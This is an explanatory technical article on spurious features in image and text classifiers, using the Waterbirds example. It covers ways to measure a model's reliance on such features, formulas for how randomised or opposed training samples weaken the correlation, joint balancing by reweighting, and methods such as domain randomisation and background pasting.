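# Randomising spurious features in training data, and when it makes a model rely on them less

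## Spurious features and how reliance on them is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, using a rule it learns from examples that people have labelled. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in those examples only because of how someone collected them, and does not predict it in the intended use. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites neural networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Some authors call a spurious feature a nuisance feature, and experimenters who add one to the data themselves usually call it a cue.

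One remedy is to give the feature random or contrary values in the training data, so that it carries little or no information about the label. Judging whether this works requires examining both the data and the trained model.

Suppose a model has to label photographs of birds as "waterbird" or "landbird". The core feature, the property that ought to decide the label, is the bird itself. The background is a spurious feature. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, but a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a widely used dataset with this correlation, called Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of landscapes. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

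Standard training adjusts a model to minimise its average loss, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. This average doesn't distinguish predictions based on the bird from predictions based on the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation that also holds in the test set can improve a model's score, so training encourages a network to use both features without favouring the right one.

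Which feature a model relies on depends a good deal on how easy the feature is to learn. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on data where two features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matched how easily a simple classifier could read those features from an untrained network. In some of their other experiments, networks favoured an easy feature that only weakly predicted the label over a harder, more reliable one.

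### The running example

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with both classes equally common. The core feature c always equals y. The spurious feature s is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and it equals y with probability p, the agreement rate. The background fully determines the label at p = 1, and also at p = 0, where s is always the opposite of y. At p = 1/2 it carries no information about the label. Kirichenko and colleagues list group sizes for Waterbirds in which 4,555 of the 4,795 birds appear on their usual background, so p is about 0.95.

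A bias-aligned sample is one whose spurious feature has the value usual for its label (s = y), and a bias-conflicting sample has the value usual for the other label (s = −y). The terms come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which defines them by whether a rule that uses only the spurious feature would classify the sample correctly. Some real samples fit neither category, so Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, add bias-neutral samples, which carry no value that notably predicts the label. Even with a low threshold for "notably", they found a biased value in only 8% of the samples when they looked at gender and skateboards in the photo collection COCO, compared with 100% in the usual benchmarks. Much of the experimental evidence on spurious features therefore comes from more heavily biased data than practitioners tend to encounter.

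A very small model shows the pull of the background. Suppose the model computes a score a·c + b·s and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. Here a is the weight on the bird and b the weight on the background. Multiply the score by y and the result, the margin, is positive for a right answer. It equals a + b on aligned samples and a − b on conflicting ones. Take the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and fix a at 2. With b = 0 the loss is 0.127 on every sample. With b = 1 it falls to 0.049 on aligned samples and rises to 0.313 on conflicting ones, and at p = 0.95 the average comes to 0.062. Using the background has halved the loss. (A larger a would lower it as well, so either feature will serve.)

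### Removing, randomising and opposing the feature

An experimenter who wants to weaken that pull can change the background of a training image in three ways.

Removing the feature means putting the bird on plain grey, so that s = 0. The margin on this sample is a, whatever the value of b, so the loss is 0.127 whether the model ignores backgrounds or relies on them heavily. Training on the sample can strengthen the model's use of the bird, but it does not push the model to use the background any more or less.

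Randomising means choosing the background by a coin flip, regardless of the label, so half of these samples are aligned and half conflicting. Using the background raises their average loss from 0.127 (b = 0) to 0.181 (b = 1), because a confident push in the wrong direction increases the loss more than a push in the right direction reduces it.

Opposing means setting s = −y. Every opposed sample then penalises the background-using model by 0.313, the strongest correction per image. Opposing can overshoot, because in a dataset of only opposed samples the background is perfectly informative again, and a model with b = −1 would do very well on it. The next section works out how the result for a mixed dataset depends on the proportions of the mixture.

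Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on ordinary images with backgrounds and recorded its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. This accuracy was 73.8% after training with p = 0.95, 75.2% after training on birds against grey, and 91.9% after training with balanced backgrounds (p = 1/2). Removing the background therefore helped much less than making it uninformative. Some of the shortfall after grey training may not be reliance on the background in the strict sense, since busy scenes are also unlike the grey images used for fine-tuning. The networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection in which backgrounds already go with certain objects, and training on grey images did nothing to undo that.

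Removing a cue can also leave some of it behind. The same paper reports this for images made of two stacked pictures, where the cue is a handwritten 0 or 1 on top. Blacking out the top half does not quite remove the cue, because an empty area looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels, than like a 0.

### A property of the data and a property of the model

Anyone with the background labels can check by counting whether the background still predicts the label in a dataset. This doesn't show whether a trained network uses the background, though people often infer one from the other. A network can use the background when it no longer predicts the label, and can ignore it when it still does.

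Nam and colleagues showed that a model does not always use a strong spurious correlation in its training data. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit agreed in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour, and the digit was the spurious feature, training on biased data barely lowered accuracy, from 100% to 99.97%. Colour is easier to learn than the digit, so the network gained nothing by relying on the digit.

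*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite case. A network that had learned to use a small box as a cue was trained further on images without any box, so its latest training data contained no correlation between the cue and the label. It then scored 75.7% with the box absent and 23.6% with the box in random positions.

### Testing the model

From here on, reliance means how much a model's output changes when the spurious feature changes and everything else stays the same. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure it for a single image as the drop in the predicted class's score when they remove the cue. They note that the predicted label may stay the same. For example, the small model above, with a = 2 and b = 1, classifies every image correctly, including conflicting ones, but replacing water with land behind a waterbird cuts its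 score from 3 to 1. Accuracy tests detect reliance only when it is strong enough to make some answers wrong.

Most published tests count correct answers, because this is simple and needs no access to the model's scores. The table gives invented results for two models in the running example. Model A uses the bird and is correct on 95% of images, whatever the background. Model B relies on the background and is correct on 99% of aligned images and 39% of conflicting ones.

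| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data, p = 0.95 | 95% | 96% |
| Worst group | 95% | 39% |
| Background removed | 95% | 93% |
| Background randomised | 95% | 69% |
| Background kept, bird randomised | 50% | 80% |
| Background decoded from inside the network | 90% | 97% |

Model B scores higher on ordinary test data because those data share the training set's bias, so 95% of the images suit the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found the same effect in a controlled experiment where they added a coloured patch, a matching background or an overall colour cast to pictures of clothing. The more closely the cue followed the label in training, the higher the accuracy on test images with the same correlation, and the lower on test images with random cues.

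Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy across groups of test examples, with one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that a network with standard training got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% in its worst group. To use the measure, someone must first identify the spurious feature and label it in the test images. A low score is good evidence that the model fails on a group, but weaker evidence that the spurious feature is the reason, since there can be other causes, such as birds that are hard to tell apart.

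Testing on images with the background removed barely distinguishes the two models, because Model B can recognise birds well enough when it has no other cue. Like a cue-free training sample, a cue-free test contains no images in which a model could rely on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even their network trained at p = 1, which had 38.4% accuracy in its worst group on ordinary images, scored 94% on birds against a grey background.

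Randomising the background in test images shows how much a model relies on it. Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves traces that may themselves cause errors, so Xiao and colleagues pasted every object twice, once onto a background from another image of the same class and once onto a background from a class picked at random. They measured reliance on the background as the difference in accuracy between the two. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 for networks trained on a smaller set with nine broad classes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) still found an effect when they moved objects onto less and less fitting backgrounds and tested 35 vision models of several designs. Accuracy fell in every model, by roughly 9 to 19 points between the best-matched and worst-matched scenes.

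The fifth row reverses the test, as Lubana and colleagues did, by keeping the cue, replacing the rest of the image with something random, and counting how often the prediction still follows the cue. A model that ignores the background scores at chance, which is 50% with two classes. Model B follows the background four times out of five. A related test shows the model the cue without the object. Bersch and colleagues found that six representative models named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of empty scenes, in a task with about a thousand classes. This shows that the models can use the background, but not that they do so when the object is visible, so the result is best read alongside a test with randomised backgrounds.

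The last row reports a different kind of test, in which researchers record the network's internal activations, its representation of the image, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the background from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the background, but the network may not use it. In the table, both models' activations contain this information, but only Model B depends on it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the upper layers of an untrained network, which could not have been relying on any feature.

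In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the information that probes can decode from it. They erased one grammatical property at a time from its representations and measured how accurately it still predicted words. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech lowered it to 12.3%, although erasing the same number of random directions also lowered it to 56.5%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with importance to the task. Failure to decode a feature is more informative. If no probe beats guessing, the network is very unlikely to be using the feature, though the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that this holds only if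 the probe was powerful enough to find it.

Decoding is still useful because people build new classifiers on top of old networks. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) studied a network that predicted whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Training that concentrated on the worst group had raised its worst-group accuracy to 86.3%, but a probe could still decode gender 92.5% of the time. They then trained a new final layer on the original, biased data, keeping the rest of the network frozen. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for a network with no debiasing that was retrained in the same way.

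## How mixing changes the correlation between feature and label

Suppose an experimenter gives new backgrounds to some of the training images and leaves the rest alone. How well the background then predicts the label depends on the agreement rate p of the untouched images, the agreement rate q of the altered ones, and the debiased share m, which is the altered fraction of the final training set.

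### The agreement rate of a mixture

An image drawn from the mixture is an original with probability 1 − m and an altered one with probability m. The agreement rate of the whole is therefore

p′ = (1 − m)p + mq.

Randomised samples have q = 1/2, because a coin flip matches the label half the time. Opposed samples have q = 0. Suppose we have 1,000 bird photographs with p = 0.95 and alter 200 of them, chosen at random. Of the 800 unaltered photographs, 760 show a bird on its usual background. Giving the other 200 random backgrounds adds about 100 matches, so p′ = 0.86. Giving them opposed backgrounds adds none, so p′ = 0.76.

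When the two classes are equally common and have the same agreement rate, the correlation between s and y is 2p′ − 1. Both variables then have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of the product s·y, which is +1 on aligned samples and −1 on conflicting ones. The same factor appears in the two-class data model of Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, where the average value of the spurious feature within a class is proportional to 2p − 1 and vanishes at p = 1/2. Putting in the two values of q gives:

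- randomised samples: 2p′ − 1 = (1 − m)(2p − 1)
- opposed samples: 2p′ − 1 = 2p(1 − m) − 1

Mixing in randomised samples multiplies the correlation by 1 − m. If they make up a fifth of the data, the correlation falls by a fifth, and it disappears only at m = 1, when no original samples are left. Opposed samples can cancel it at a much smaller share, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) derive as m = 1 − 1/(2p) in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*. For p = 0.95, this share is 0.474. Beyond it the correlation becomes negative, reaching −0.24 at m = 0.6 and −1 at m = 1.

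At p = 0.95, one opposed image lowers the correlation as much as 2.1 randomised ones, because half of all random backgrounds happen to match the bird. But the right share of images to oppose depends on p. Opposing 47.4% of them brings the correlation to zero if p is 0.95, but to −0.16 if p is 0.8. Random backgrounds are safer when nobody has measured p carefully, because they cannot push the correlation past zero at any share.

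### How much evidence the feature still carries

We can use an ideal predictor to see how strongly a feature should affect a prediction, which the correlation doesn't show. This predictor outputs each label's true probability in the training mixture, given the features. If the background is the only feature, the odds of a waterbird on a water background are p′ to 1 − p′. The natural logarithm of these odds, log(p′/(1 − p′)), measures the evidence that a water background provides. It is zero at p′ = 1/2, negative below that, and infinite at p′ = 1.

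The table gives p′ for several mixtures, with the evidence in brackets.

| Debiased share m | Randomised, p = 1 | Randomised, p = 0.95 | Opposed, p = 1 | Opposed, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (infinite) | 0.950 (2.94) | 1 (infinite) | 0.950 (2.94) |
| 0.02 | 0.990 (4.60) | 0.941 (2.77) | 0.980 (3.89) | 0.931 (2.60) |
| 0.1 | 0.950 (2.94) | 0.905 (2.25) | 0.900 (2.20) | 0.855 (1.77) |
| 0.5 | 0.750 (1.10) | 0.725 (0.97) | 0.500 (0) | 0.475 (−0.10) |

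The first few randomised samples make by far the most difference when the correlation was perfect. At p = 1, randomising 2% of the images lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.98, but it takes the odds from infinite to 99 to 1. The odds depend on the number of conflicting samples, and 20 randomised images in a set of 1,000 raise that number from zero to about ten. At p = 0.95 the set already contains 50 conflicting images, and the same 20 randomised ones raise the number only to about 59. (Some papers state the bias in this form. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, use a "bias ratio" equal to the proportion of conflicting samples, so a low ratio means a strong bias.)

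The Waterbirds results of Kirichenko and colleagues fit this pattern. Increasing the share of conflicting images from 0% to 5% raised worst-group accuracy by about 35 points, and increasing it from 5% to 50% added only another 18.

### When a core feature competes with the background

Real images also show the bird. Let the core feature c point to the right label with probability r, and let c and s be independent given the label, meaning that among waterbirds, say, the hard-to-recognise ones are no more common on land than on water. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* calls such features complementary; *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) also describes an earlier method that combines a core and a spurious prediction by adding their log-odds. Bayes' rule gives the same sum for the ideal predictor. With c and s coded as ±1 and equally common classes, the log-odds of "waterbird"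 are

c · log(r/(1 − r)) + s · log(p′/(1 − p′)).

This holds for the mixture as long as the bird is equally recognisable in original and altered images and nothing else in an image shows whether the image has been altered.

If the core feature is never wrong (r = 1), its term is infinite, while the background's term is finite whenever p′ is below 1. The ideal predictor then ignores the background, even if only a handful of samples conflict. If no samples conflict, bird and background always agree, so a rule based on either is perfect.

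Park and colleagues analysed a linear classifier trained indefinitely in this situation, on unlimited data with an exponential loss. The weight on the core feature grows without bound, while the weight on a spurious feature settles at ½·log(p/(1 − p)), which is half the evidence defined above and equals 1.47 at p = 0.95. Changing the background therefore shifts the classifier's score by 2.94, but this shift affects the predicted probability less and less as the core term grows. Some of the effect remains after any finite amount of training, which is one reason trained networks depart from the ideal.

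The core feature is rarely perfect, though. Birds can be small, blurred or mislabelled. When r is below 1, the ideal predictor keeps some weight on the background until p′ reaches 1/2, but if bird and background point to different labels it goes with the more reliable of the two. It therefore follows the bird once p′ < r. With randomised samples this happens at

m > (p − r)/(p − 1/2),

and with opposed samples at m > 1 − r/p. For p = 0.95 and r = 0.85 the thresholds are 0.222 and 0.105. The next table shows the ideal predictor's output for an image whose bird looks like a waterbird, at different shares of randomised samples.

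| Randomised share m | p′ | Probability of "waterbird" on water | Probability of "waterbird" on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 99.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 98.2% | 37.3% |
| 0.222 | 0.850 | 97.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 93.7% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Reliance falls gradually down the table, but accuracy changes in a single jump. On test images with random backgrounds, the ideal predictor is right 50% of the time when the share m is below 0.222 and 85% of the time when it is above. An experimenter who measures only accuracy would miss the gradual decline, and wouldn't see that the background still moves the probability by 25 points at m = 0.5.

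Opposed samples bring a second danger point. Past m = 0.842, p′ drops below 0.15, and the reversed background outweighs the bird.

Randomising the background also lowers accuracy on data like the original training set, where following the background gives 95% accuracy and following the bird gives 85%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that discarding unstable features wastes information. It proposes using the core feature's predictions in place of labels to relearn what the spurious feature indicates wherever the model is deployed. This objection is reasonable when the correlation still holds in some form at deployment, but weaker when developers don't know where the model will be used or can't collect data there.

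*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a widely used dataset in which the core feature is deliberately weaker than the spurious one. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so r = 0.75. The digits are red or green, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another. Pooling the two sets equally is a mixture with m = 1/2 and q = 0.8, which gives p′ = 0.85. Because this is greater than r, the ideal predictor uses colour. An ordinary network trained on these data scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on a test set where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A rule that used colour alone would have scored 85% and 10%. By the formula above, the ideal predictor would use the digit instead once randomised colours made up more than 28.6% of the pooled data.

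*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced this dataset to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, and calculated the ideal predictions. Converted to probabilities, these give the label indicated by the digit a 94% chance when the colour agrees and 35% when it doesn't. In a second case, the digit was right 90% of the time and the colour 77.5%. The ideal predictor then always chose the label indicated by the digit, as a predictor that ignored colour would, but gave it a probability of 97% when the colour agreed and 72% when it didn't. When the colour correlation was reversed, its squared-error loss was 0.28, against 0.18 for the predictor that ignored colour, because its confidence was too high when the colour agreed with the digit and too low when it didn't.

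These thresholds apply only when there is a single spurious feature. The benchmark UrbanCars, on which Mertia and colleagues tested several methods, has two, the background and an object next to the car. If two such features are independent given the label, their evidence adds up and can outweigh a core feature that is more reliable than either. With p = 0.95 for both and r = 0.85, each p′ has to fall below 0.704 before the ideal predictor follows the core feature when both spurious features contradict it. If the experimenter picks the images to randomise separately for each feature, this requires a randomised share of 0.55 for each, compared with 0.22 when there is only one.

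### More than two classes

With K classes, suppose the spurious feature has K values, each the usual one for a different class, as when every digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour. Let p be the share of samples with the usual value, and let the rest be spread evenly over the other K − 1 values. A value drawn at random now matches the label with probability 1/K, so randomised samples give

p′ = (1 − m)p + m/K,

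and the feature carries no information at p′ = 1/K. Opposed samples still give p′ = (1 − m)p, provided that their wrong values are spread evenly too. They cancel the correlation at m = 1 − 1/(Kp). For ten classes and p = 0.95 that is 0.895, compared with 0.474 for two classes. Opposed samples lose most of their advantage here, because nine out of ten random colours are wrong already. One opposed sample is worth only about 1.12 randomised ones.

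How the wrong values are chosen matters more. Suppose each altered digit gets the usual colour of the next digit up, so that an altered 3 has the colour usual for a 4. If half the data is altered (m = 0.5), 3s have their own usual colour 47.5% of the time, the 4's colour 50.3% of the time, and rarely any other, so colour still narrows the answer down to two digits. When there are more than two classes, altering samples this way cannot make colour independent of the label, whatever share is altered.

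With K classes, if the spurious feature's errors are spread evenly over the other classes, its evidence for the usual class against any one other class is log((K − 1)p′/(1 − p′)). At p′ = 0.95, this is 5.14 for ten classes, compared with 2.94 for two. If the core feature's errors are also spread evenly, its evidence grows in the same way, so the condition p′ < r does not change. The randomised share needed is then (p − r)/(p − 1/K), which for ten classes is 0.118 at p = 0.95 and r = 0.85.

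In real datasets, feature values rarely match labels one to one, so a single agreement rate can't describe how they are related. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses the full table of counts to estimate p(y|z), the probability of each label y given each feature value z. It adds log p(y|z) to the network's outputs during training and leaves the data unchanged. The added term supplies the feature's evidence about the label, so the network only has to learn what the feature doesn't explain.

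### Adding samples or replacing them

The formulas use shares, so adding altered images to the originals has a different effect from replacing originals with them. Replacing 200 of 1,000 images gives m = 0.2, while adding 200 gives m = 200/1,200, or about 0.167. In general, adding n samples to N gives m = n/(N + n), so reaching a given share m takes n = N·m/(1 − m) new samples.

In the two-class example, balancing the set by adding opposed samples takes N(2p − 1) of them. A set of 1,000 images with 950 aligned and 50 conflicting needs 900 new opposed images to reach 950 of each. Swapping the backgrounds of existing images instead takes 474 swaps if the images are picked at random, but only 450 if all of them are aligned, because swapping the background of an image that already conflicts does not improve the balance.

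Adding randomised samples to the originals weakens the correlation but can never remove it. Adding 1,000 to 1,000 originals halves it, and adding 9,000 still leaves a tenth of it. It takes far fewer images to make the ideal predictor follow the bird when it conflicts with the spurious feature. With r = 0.85, just over 285 added randomised images or just under 120 opposed ones are enough.

### Joint balancing

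Someone who cannot make new images can still change the correlation by selecting or weighting the ones they have. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the jointly balanced version Q of a distribution P as

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

where X is the input, Y the label and Z the spurious feature. The fraction is a weight that depends only on the combination of label and feature. It is above 1 for combinations that are rarer than they would be if Y and Z were independent, and below 1 for those that are more common. Summing over all inputs gives Q(Y, Z) = P(Y)P(Z), which is what independence means. The overall shares of each label and each feature value stay the same, and so does the range of images within each combination.

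In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), Puli, Zhang and colleagues call the result the nuisance-randomised distribution and write the weight as P(Y)/P(Y|Z), which is the same quantity. They reach this distribution by weighting, or by drawing label and feature separately and generating an image to fit both. Their results hold for any feature distribution that gives every value some probability, so the backgrounds need not keep their original proportions.

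Waterbirds is a convenient worked example. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the size of each group. The table below uses those counts but corrects the group names, which the paper swaps.

| Group | Images | Kept by subsampling | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
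| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 56 | 0.27 | 288 |

Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, with equal classes and equal backgrounds.

Reweighting keeps all 4,795 images. Of these, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds, so if bird type and background were independent, about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 images would show waterbirds on land. There are only 56, so each gets a weight of 825/56, or 14.73. After weighting, 74% of landbirds and 74% of waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer helps predict the bird type. The agreement rate is still 63%, because landbirds and land backgrounds are both common and often coincide by chance. Independence gives an agreement rate of 1/2 only if the classes or the backgrounds are evenly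 split.

Both methods need at least one image in every group. At p = 1, two of the four groups are empty, so P(Y, Z) is zero for them and no weight can fill them. The only remedy is to make or collect new images. Even at p = 0.95, a weight of 14.73 adds no new birds to the 56.

Balancing only the labels is easier because it requires no background labels, but it does not make label and background independent. Cutting the landbirds down to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, leaves 95% of them on land, while 95% of waterbirds are still on water. The odds ratio, which is the product of the two aligned counts divided by the product of the two conflicting ones, is 3,498 × 1,057 / (184 × 56) = 359. Under independence it would be 1. Doubling the weight of every waterbird doubles one factor in the numerator and one in the denominator, so the ratio stays at 359. The same is true of doubling the weight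 of every image with a water background. Balancing the labels, the backgrounds, or first one and then the other therefore leaves the association intact.

Balancing the labels can also skew a feature that was evenly distributed. In an example adapted from Schrouff and colleagues, a dataset has 100 waterbirds, all on water, and 300 landbirds, 100 of them on water, so half of the 400 images have a water background. If landbirds are randomly removed until 100 remain, about two thirds of the remaining images have a water background.

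Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method on validation images with background labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.5% without balancing, 82.4% after subsampling the classes and 89.1% after subsampling the groups. Reweighting gave 86.1% for classes and 87.6% for groups. These differences are modest, and some are within the variation between runs. Schrouff and colleagues found a larger gap when they predicted whether readers had rated Amazon reviews as helpful, using altered spellings of common words such as "the" as the cue. On test reviews where the cue was unrelated to the label, worst-group accuracy was 9.2% for a model trained on balanced labels and 39.9% for one trained on jointly balanced data.

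## Ways of making randomised and opposed samples

Making a randomised or opposed sample requires changing the spurious feature and nothing else. This is easy in a simulator, harder in a photograph and often very hard in a sentence.

### What an edit has to achieve

Causal language helps explain why random values work. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) uses photographs of cows and camels as an example. The country where a photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so cows tend to appear in pasture and camels in desert, although neither the animal nor the landscape causes the other. If an experimenter moved each animal to a landscape chosen by coin flip, the country would no longer influence the landscape, and the landscape would carry no information about the animal. Statisticians call forcing a variable to take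 a value in this way an intervention.

Moving cows to deserts is rarely practical, but editing the photographs can imitate it. Write an image as x = f(s, c), where f stands for everything that turns the spurious feature s and the core feature c into pixels. The edit succeeds if

edit(f(s, c)) = f(s′, c),

where s′ is the newly drawn value. In words, the edited photograph has to match the one that the camera would have taken after the move.

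Ilse and colleagues tried this on the red and green digits described earlier, where flipped labels limit a classifier that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. Randomly changing the hue of the training images and shifting their position raised accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1% on the test set with reversed colours.

The equation holds only if the edit meets several requirements. The new value must not depend on the label. This can go wrong when the new values come from the dataset itself: a program that borrows backgrounds only from photographs of the same kind of bird changes every image and leaves the agreement rate where it was. (Opposed samples depend on the label on purpose, which is why their share needs watching.)

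Randomising must also leave the core feature intact. Ilse and colleagues considered ten common image edits, including rotation, flipping and changes of brightness. Applying all ten instead of a suitable few lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 70.5% on rotated digits, and from 74.9% to 58.8% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Random rotation alone did a lot of harm on that collection. Rotating a picture of a horse leaves the label correct, but it removes the usual upright posture, which helps a network recognise the horse.

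The edit also has to produce all the values of the feature that will turn up in use, and it has to reach every part of the input that carries the feature. In a simulation with five spurious and five core variables, Ilse and colleagues added noise to all five spurious variables and matched the error of a model that saw only the core variables. With noise on at least three spurious variables, the model still did better than one trained without noise, even if some core variables also received noise.

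Finally, the edit must leave no trace that helps to predict the label. If an experimenter gives new backgrounds only to waterbirds, the rough outline left around each pasted bird becomes a new spurious feature that identifies waterbirds. Editing both classes equally often doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network could learn to use the background in images without a rough outline and ignore it in the others. It is safer to cut out and paste every bird, including those that end up on their usual kind of background.

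### Redrawing a simulator's settings

In a simulator, the experimenter sets the spurious feature before generating the image, so the equation holds automatically. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) uses this to distinguish domain randomisation, which varies the settings from which the simulator produces an observation, from data augmentation, which can only alter the finished observation.

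Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to train networks that locate an object on a table, so that a robot can pick it up. They started with the shapes of eight simple objects and a simulated table. For each training image, the simulator drew new values for:

- the position and texture of every object
- the textures of the table, floor, robot and surroundings
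- the number and shape of up to ten distracting objects
- the number, position and character of the lights
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
- the noise in the image

The textures were deliberately unrealistic: plain colours, gradients and checks in random colours. The output was a large set of images, each labelled with the object's exact coordinates.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the reasoning as a formula in which training minimises the loss averaged over relevant properties, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, with the two drawn independently. If the label does not depend on the irrelevant properties, this encourages predictions that ignore them. The argument also applies to a feature that never varies in the original simulator. For example, a table that is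 always grey can't help predict where the object is, but a network trained on those images may still fail when the table is brown.

Tobin and colleagues' networks located objects in real photographs with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the best networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

The method can fail when the random settings leave out something that varies in the real world. Accuracy became much worse with fewer than 1,000 different textures. When the training images contained no distracting objects, the error on real scenes with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the camera raised the error for an object alone on the table only from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, and leaving out image noise made almost no difference. Someone therefore has to guess in advance which properties of the real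 world will vary, and how widely. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual precaution of calibrating the simulator against the real system first, so that the random versions cover the variation found there. Tobin and colleagues likewise placed their simulated camera by hand near the real viewpoint, then varied its position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm.

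### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

In photographs, the object has to be separated from its background after the picture is taken. Xiao and colleagues started with ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object, and used a standard program, GrabCut, to trace the object's outline inside the box. To make a new background, they took a second photograph, deleted its object and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery. Then they pasted the first object onto this background.

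They decided against filling the hole with a neural network trained to complete pictures, because such a network brings in correlations of its own. For example, it might add an insect when completing a flower.

The sets with same-class and random-class backgrounds, described earlier, contain aligned and randomised samples. A third set contains opposed samples, with each background taken from the next class in a fixed order. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on five versions of the data. The task has nine classes, so guessing would score 11%.

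| Training backgrounds | Ordinary test images | Same class | Random class | Next class | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 63.2% |
| Same class | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 61.7% |
| Random class | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 74.9% |
| Next class | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 59.6% |
| Black | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% | 84.2% |

The network trained on random backgrounds did about equally well whatever the background was. The one trained only on next-class backgrounds overcorrected, scoring 78.1% when the background came from the next class and 48.5% when it matched the object. The formulas predict this for a dataset of only opposed samples. Training on black backgrounds gave the lowest accuracy on random scenes, 35.9%, since that network had never had to recognise an object against a visible background.

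Training on random backgrounds seems to lower accuracy on ordinary images by about 13 points, from 86.0% to 73.2%. Part of the drop comes from losing a useful cue, but pasting itself also lowers accuracy. The network trained on same-class backgrounds, which preserve the cue, still scored only 75.0% on ordinary images.

Xiao and colleagues discarded images on which GrabCut failed to cut out the object, but removed bad outlines by hand only from the test set, so some training objects probably retain parts of their original backgrounds. An object's size can also indicate its class. The network trained on black backgrounds correctly classified about 23% of images in which a blank or filled-in box had replaced the object, presumably from the size of the box.

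Cue-free images have a related problem, because plain black is also a kind of background. Bersch and colleagues therefore placed their cut-out objects on black, white and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones.

### Swapping words

In text, the spurious feature sometimes consists of a few identifiable words, as when doctors in a dataset are usually "he" and nurses usually "she". *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes how several groups dealt with such cases. In counterfactual data augmentation, Lu and colleagues (2018) swapped every gendered word for its counterpart and kept both versions of each sentence. In counterfactual data substitution, Maudslay and colleagues (2019) replaced words in the original text at random.

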